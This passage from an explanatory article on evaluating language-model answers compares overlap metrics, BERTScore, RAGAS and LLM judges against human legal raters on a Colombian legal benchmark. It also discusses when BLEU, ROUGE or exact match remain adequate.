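This affects how to read the paper's headline result, that no model's answer correctness exceeded 0.451. Individual answers averaged 0.373, with 39% below 0.3 and only 6% above 0.7. That average is low, but it doesn't mean that 37% of the answers were right. The legal team rated the answers considerably more favorably, as described below.

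A claim can also be checked against source documents, without a reference answer. Michaels and Johnson had Claude Sonnet 4.6 check each claim against the papers that the answer cited. They built the system for a competition, whose organisers scored the same answers against hidden reference answers.

| System | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | Key facts covered | Claims supported by cited papers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
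| Gemma 4 with retrieved passages | 0.132 | 0.118 | 0.210 | 0.741 |
| The same, with filtering | 0.126 | 0.076 | 0.152 | 0.758 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.188 | 0.227 | 0.308 | 0.417 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.169 | 0.157 | 0.443 | 0.528 |

GPT-5.5 had the highest ROUGE-L and BERTScore, but its cited papers supported only 42% of its claims. The other 58% may still be true, since Michaels and Johnson think the model mostly answered from its training, and it covered more of the key facts than either Gemma system. Whether source support or truth matters more depends on whether readers need to be able to verify the answer.

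The filtered system declined to answer when its passages lacked the answer. This lowered its ROUGE-L score because a refusal shares few words with any reference answer, even though refusing is better than inventing an answer. The support figures are rough because they come from 47 questions and one LLM judge whose scores nobody had compared with human ratings.

### LLM judges

An LLM judge grades an answer, often using a reference and a rubric (a list of grading criteria). Manrique and colleagues used GPT-5.4 as a second, independent check on the RAGAS scores for 350 of the written questions. GPT-5.4 split each reference into separate ideas only once, so every model was graded against the same list. For each answer, it then recorded which ideas the answer covered or contradicted, checked the cited laws, and graded legal adequacy from 1 to 5.

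The two scores ranked the 15 models almost identically (Spearman's ρ = 0.97) but agreed less on individual answers (ρ = 0.56). Their agreement is also weak evidence that either is right, since both relied on language models and the same references.

The human check is therefore more informative. A legal expert and two students, who looked up every cited law, graded 323 of the answers without seeing the judge's grades or the models' names. Their ranking of the models agreed with the judge's at 0.88. Their grades were about half a point higher on average, and the gap was much larger on whether a practising lawyer would find the answer useful.

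| | LLM judge | Legal team |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average legal adequacy (1 to 5) | 2.32 | 2.85 |
| Answers useful to a practising lawyer | 8.8% | 41.8% |

If both percentages refer to the same 323 answers, the judge rated about 28 of them useful and the human raters about 135. The judge's ratings would have served someone choosing between models well, but they would have badly misled someone deciding whether lawyers could use the answers.

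The judge and the legal team disagreed mostly in the middle of the scale. The legal team agreed with 89% of the judge's 1s and 90% of its 5s, so a practical approach would be to accept those grades and have an expert grade the rest. The ranking is less certain than 0.88 suggests, because the team graded only about 21 answers per model. At that sample size, a usefulness rate of 42% has a standard error of about 11 points.

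The judge did better on a narrower question. It classified 5,140 numbered citations of laws and rulings. Of these, 53.2% were correct, 45.2% pointed to a real law that did not support the claim, and 1.6% pointed to one that didn't exist. The share of correct citations ranged from 90% for GPT-5.4 to 23% for Nemotron 49B. GPT-5.4 was also the judge, so it graded its own citations, but the legal team agreed with its flags for wrong or invented citations in 91% of cases, and it raised no false alarms. When it graded legal adequacy, it was also harsher on its own answers than on other models', relative to the legal team's grades. Overlap scores tend to miss citation errors like these, because a wrong article number changes only one word.

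A judge can also measure something other than correctness. To calculate answer relevancy, RAGAS has a language model read only the answer and write questions that the answer might be responding to. The score is the similarity between those questions and the real one. An answer that gives the wrong date for the trade agreement would lead to the same question as one that gives the right date, so the score barely reflects whether the answer is true. Relevancy was high for every model, at 0.73 to 0.82, but its correlation with answer correctness was −0.46 across the models and 0.08 across individual answers. Qwen2.5 72B had the highest relevancy but ranked 12th of 15 on correctness.

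Outside tasks with expert references, model judges can agree with people much less. In *AutoMetrics*, Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-32B the instructions that human raters had followed on five tasks, including chatbot replies, code completion and travel planning. Kendall's τ between the models' grades and people's ratings ranged from 0.03 to 0.33. Without ties, a τ of 0.33 means that the judge and the people order about two thirds of pairs the same way, and 0.03 is close to chance. On three of the tasks, the best existing metric agreed with people better than GPT-4o-mini did. Both judges were small models, and the people rated general quality or accepted or rejected an output, so the results are better evidence that judges need testing than of how well the strongest judges recognise a false claim.

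Yang and colleagues counted 679 papers on text generation that used LLM judges, and only 254 (37%) compared the judges' grades with people's. In the papers that Yang's team examined by hand, judges agreed fairly well with people on overall quality, but the median correlations for fluency and coherence were around 0.4 or lower.

### Problems that the alternatives share with overlap scores

BERTScore, answer correctness and the rubric-based judge all start from a reference, so they inherit its gaps and errors. This may be one reason the judge was stricter than the legal team, who could recognise good arguments missing from the reference. Manrique and colleagues had experts review every question, and edited 93% of them at least once. One multiple-choice option still read "thirty percent (10%)", and no second expert independently reviewed the questions to measure how often experts would disagree.

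Comparing a text with a reference becomes less reliable as models improve, because the text may be better than the reference. ROUGE had this problem with summaries that were better than their references. In *NLG Evaluation*, Reiter (2026) considers such comparisons senseless once a text may be better than the human-written one. Replacing word matches with embeddings or an LLM judge doesn't help as long as the grade depends on agreement with the reference.

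Length also affects the newer scores. In the Colombian benchmark, the models' average answers ranged from 72 to 150 words, and average length correlated with answer correctness at ρ = 0.78. Across individual answers, the correlation was much weaker, at 0.21. Answers to questions that called for a full legal analysis averaged 308 words and scored 0.475, while answers to narrower questions averaged 91 words and scored 0.364. Part of this link between length and score is legitimate, since the stronger models wrote more and longer answers have room for more correct facts. The scores alone don't show how much of a model's lead comes from knowing more law and how much from writing more.

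ROUGE-L often has the opposite bias, so switching from it to claim-by-claim scoring could change how models rank even if neither score reflected a difference in accuracy.

The third shared problem is that a metric can rank models well on average but score single answers unreliably, as BLEU can. Averages can also hide rare but serious failures. Reiter's example is a medical system that gives good output 99.9% of the time and harmful output 0.1% of the time. Such a system would be unacceptable despite its excellent average.

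### How common overlap scores are, and why

Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021), in *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, checked 769 papers from 2010 to 2020 that compared translation systems. BLEU appeared in 98.8% of them, and 74.3% used only BLEU, with no human evaluation. The BLEU-only share was 82.1% in 2019 and 2020. Over the same decade, researchers proposed at least 108 new metrics, most with evidence that they agreed with human judgments better than BLEU did. But 89% of these metrics never appeared in a translation paper at the main conferences, apart from the papers that introduced them.

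The 2021 count for summarisation, described earlier, showed a similar reliance on ROUGE. The survey behind it, *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, notes that improved methods have rarely come into wide use in the field.

More recently, researchers have added new methods and kept the old ones. In a count that runs to 2025, Yang and colleagues found automatic metrics in about 95% of papers throughout. The share using LLM judges rose from less than 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025, overtaking human evaluation, which fell from 51% to 43%. BLEU remained the most common metric for translation, with the neural metric COMET second since 2022. BLEU was also the most common automatic metric for dialogue, where there are usually many good replies.

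Researchers have offered several explanations:

- Authors want to compare their results with earlier papers. Marie and colleagues suspect this is a main reason, along with a sense that people know what a difference in BLEU means.
- Reviewers expect the familiar scores. Marie and colleagues cite a conference reviewer who was suspicious because a paper reported another metric but not BLEU. Summarisation researchers have told Reiter that a new model with poor ROUGE scores is almost impossible to publish, whatever the human evaluation found.
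- Many datasets contain a single reference for each input. Yang and colleagues point out that an overlap score is a quick way to use it, and gives the same result every time.

The first reason is weaker than it looks. In 2019 and 2020, nearly 40% of translation papers copied scores from earlier papers instead of rerunning the systems, often without showing that the scores were comparable. Marie and colleagues raised one Chinese–English system's BLEU score from 36.6 to 39.5 by changing only how they split the text and treated punctuation, a larger shift than Post had found.

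None of these reasons is about whether the scores measure truth. Yang and colleagues recommend using BLEU and ROUGE only as secondary baselines, supplementing or replacing them with semantic metrics such as BERTScore, and never using word overlap to support claims about factual consistency. The last recommendation is sound, but the Colombian results cast doubt on BERTScore as a replacement for judging whether an answer is correct.

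### When an overlap score is enough

Overlap scores are faster to compute and easier to reproduce than grades from a large language model (LLM). The Colombian benchmark produced 11,055 written answers, and having two judge models grade each one required at least 22,110 LLM gradings. A laptop can calculate BLEU for the same answers in seconds. With fixed settings, BLEU also gives the same result years later, whereas the company behind an LLM judge may change or withdraw the model. Oliva and colleagues note that the same judge can give different scores when the prompt changes. Switching to a different judge can also change the scores, as it did in *KnowMT-Bench*.

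Overlap scores are most useful when the question is whether the wording has changed. Suppose a developer updates the software that runs a model and expects the answers to stay the same. The old answer is then the natural reference, rather than a human one. If ROUGE-L is 1, the two texts contain the same words in the same order, so the new answer is exactly as true as the old one. Any score below 1 is a reason to read the differences, because a wrong digit in a long answer hardly lowers ROUGE-L. The model's output also has to be repeatable, or harmless rewording will cause constant false alarms.

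An overlap score can also reveal gross failures in a large batch of outputs, though not reliably. Marie and colleagues replaced the last sentence of one system's Japanese–English output with the same token repeated 10,000 times, and BLEU dropped from 25.5 to 18.7. When they replaced it with an empty line, BLEU stayed at 25.5. A simple check for empty or very long outputs would have detected both failures.

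BLEU is also adequate for comparing versions of one translation system, or systems with similar designs and training data, such as the six similar entries in the Arabic–English evaluation. Small differences still need to be checked with another metric or human judges. At WMT in 2020, one Japanese–English system scored 1.1 BLEU points higher than another, a statistically significant lead, but the character-based metric chrF and the human judges both ranked the other system higher. A developer can use BLEU to discard clearly worse versions and have people compare the rest.

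The third use of overlap scores is for short answers in a fixed form. Oliva and colleagues consider the scores especially useful when an output is short or has to match the reference closely. They cite Liguori and colleagues' 2023 study of models that write code for cyberattacks. In that study, BLEU-4 and ROUGE-4 measured correctness poorly, while exact match, which accepts only an answer identical to the reference, and edit distance agreed best with people's judgments.

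Exact match suits many of the questions on which the models scored lowest in the Colombian benchmark. Seven of the ten lowest-scoring written questions asked for a judge's name or an article number, and the average answer correctness on them was between 0.04 and 0.10. One asked which article sets out the requirements for becoming a conciliator, a person who helps settle disputes out of court.

| Answer | Correct? | ROUGE-L | Exact match on the three numbers |
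| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Article 28 of Law 2220 of 2022 | Reference | 1 | Pass |
| Article 29 of Law 2220 of 2022 | No | 0.86 | Fail |
| Article 28 of Law 2220, passed in 2022 | Yes | 0.80 | Pass |

Overlap scores give partial credit, so an answer with the wrong article can outscore one with the right article. If the prompt asks for the article, the law and the year in separate fields, a program can compare each field with the reference and accept only a complete match. Malin and colleagues recommend exact match for yes-or-no questions, multiple-choice questions and questions about a single name, and suggest a list of accepted alternatives when an answer has several correct forms.

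Such a rigid method can still rank models well. On the multiple-choice questions, comparing one letter with the correct one, without a judge or embeddings, ranked the 15 models much as answer correctness did, with an agreement of 0.94. It did not show how often their written answers were right. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the correct option 90.5% of the time, but recognising a correct answer among four is easier than writing one.

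When the model has to answer in a sentence, a looser test checks whether the answer contains the reference. This accepts "The requirements are in Article 28 of Law 2220 of 2022", which exact match would reject for the extra words. It also accepts an answer that lists five articles including the right one, or that denies Article 28 applies, so the prompt has to ask for a single answer.
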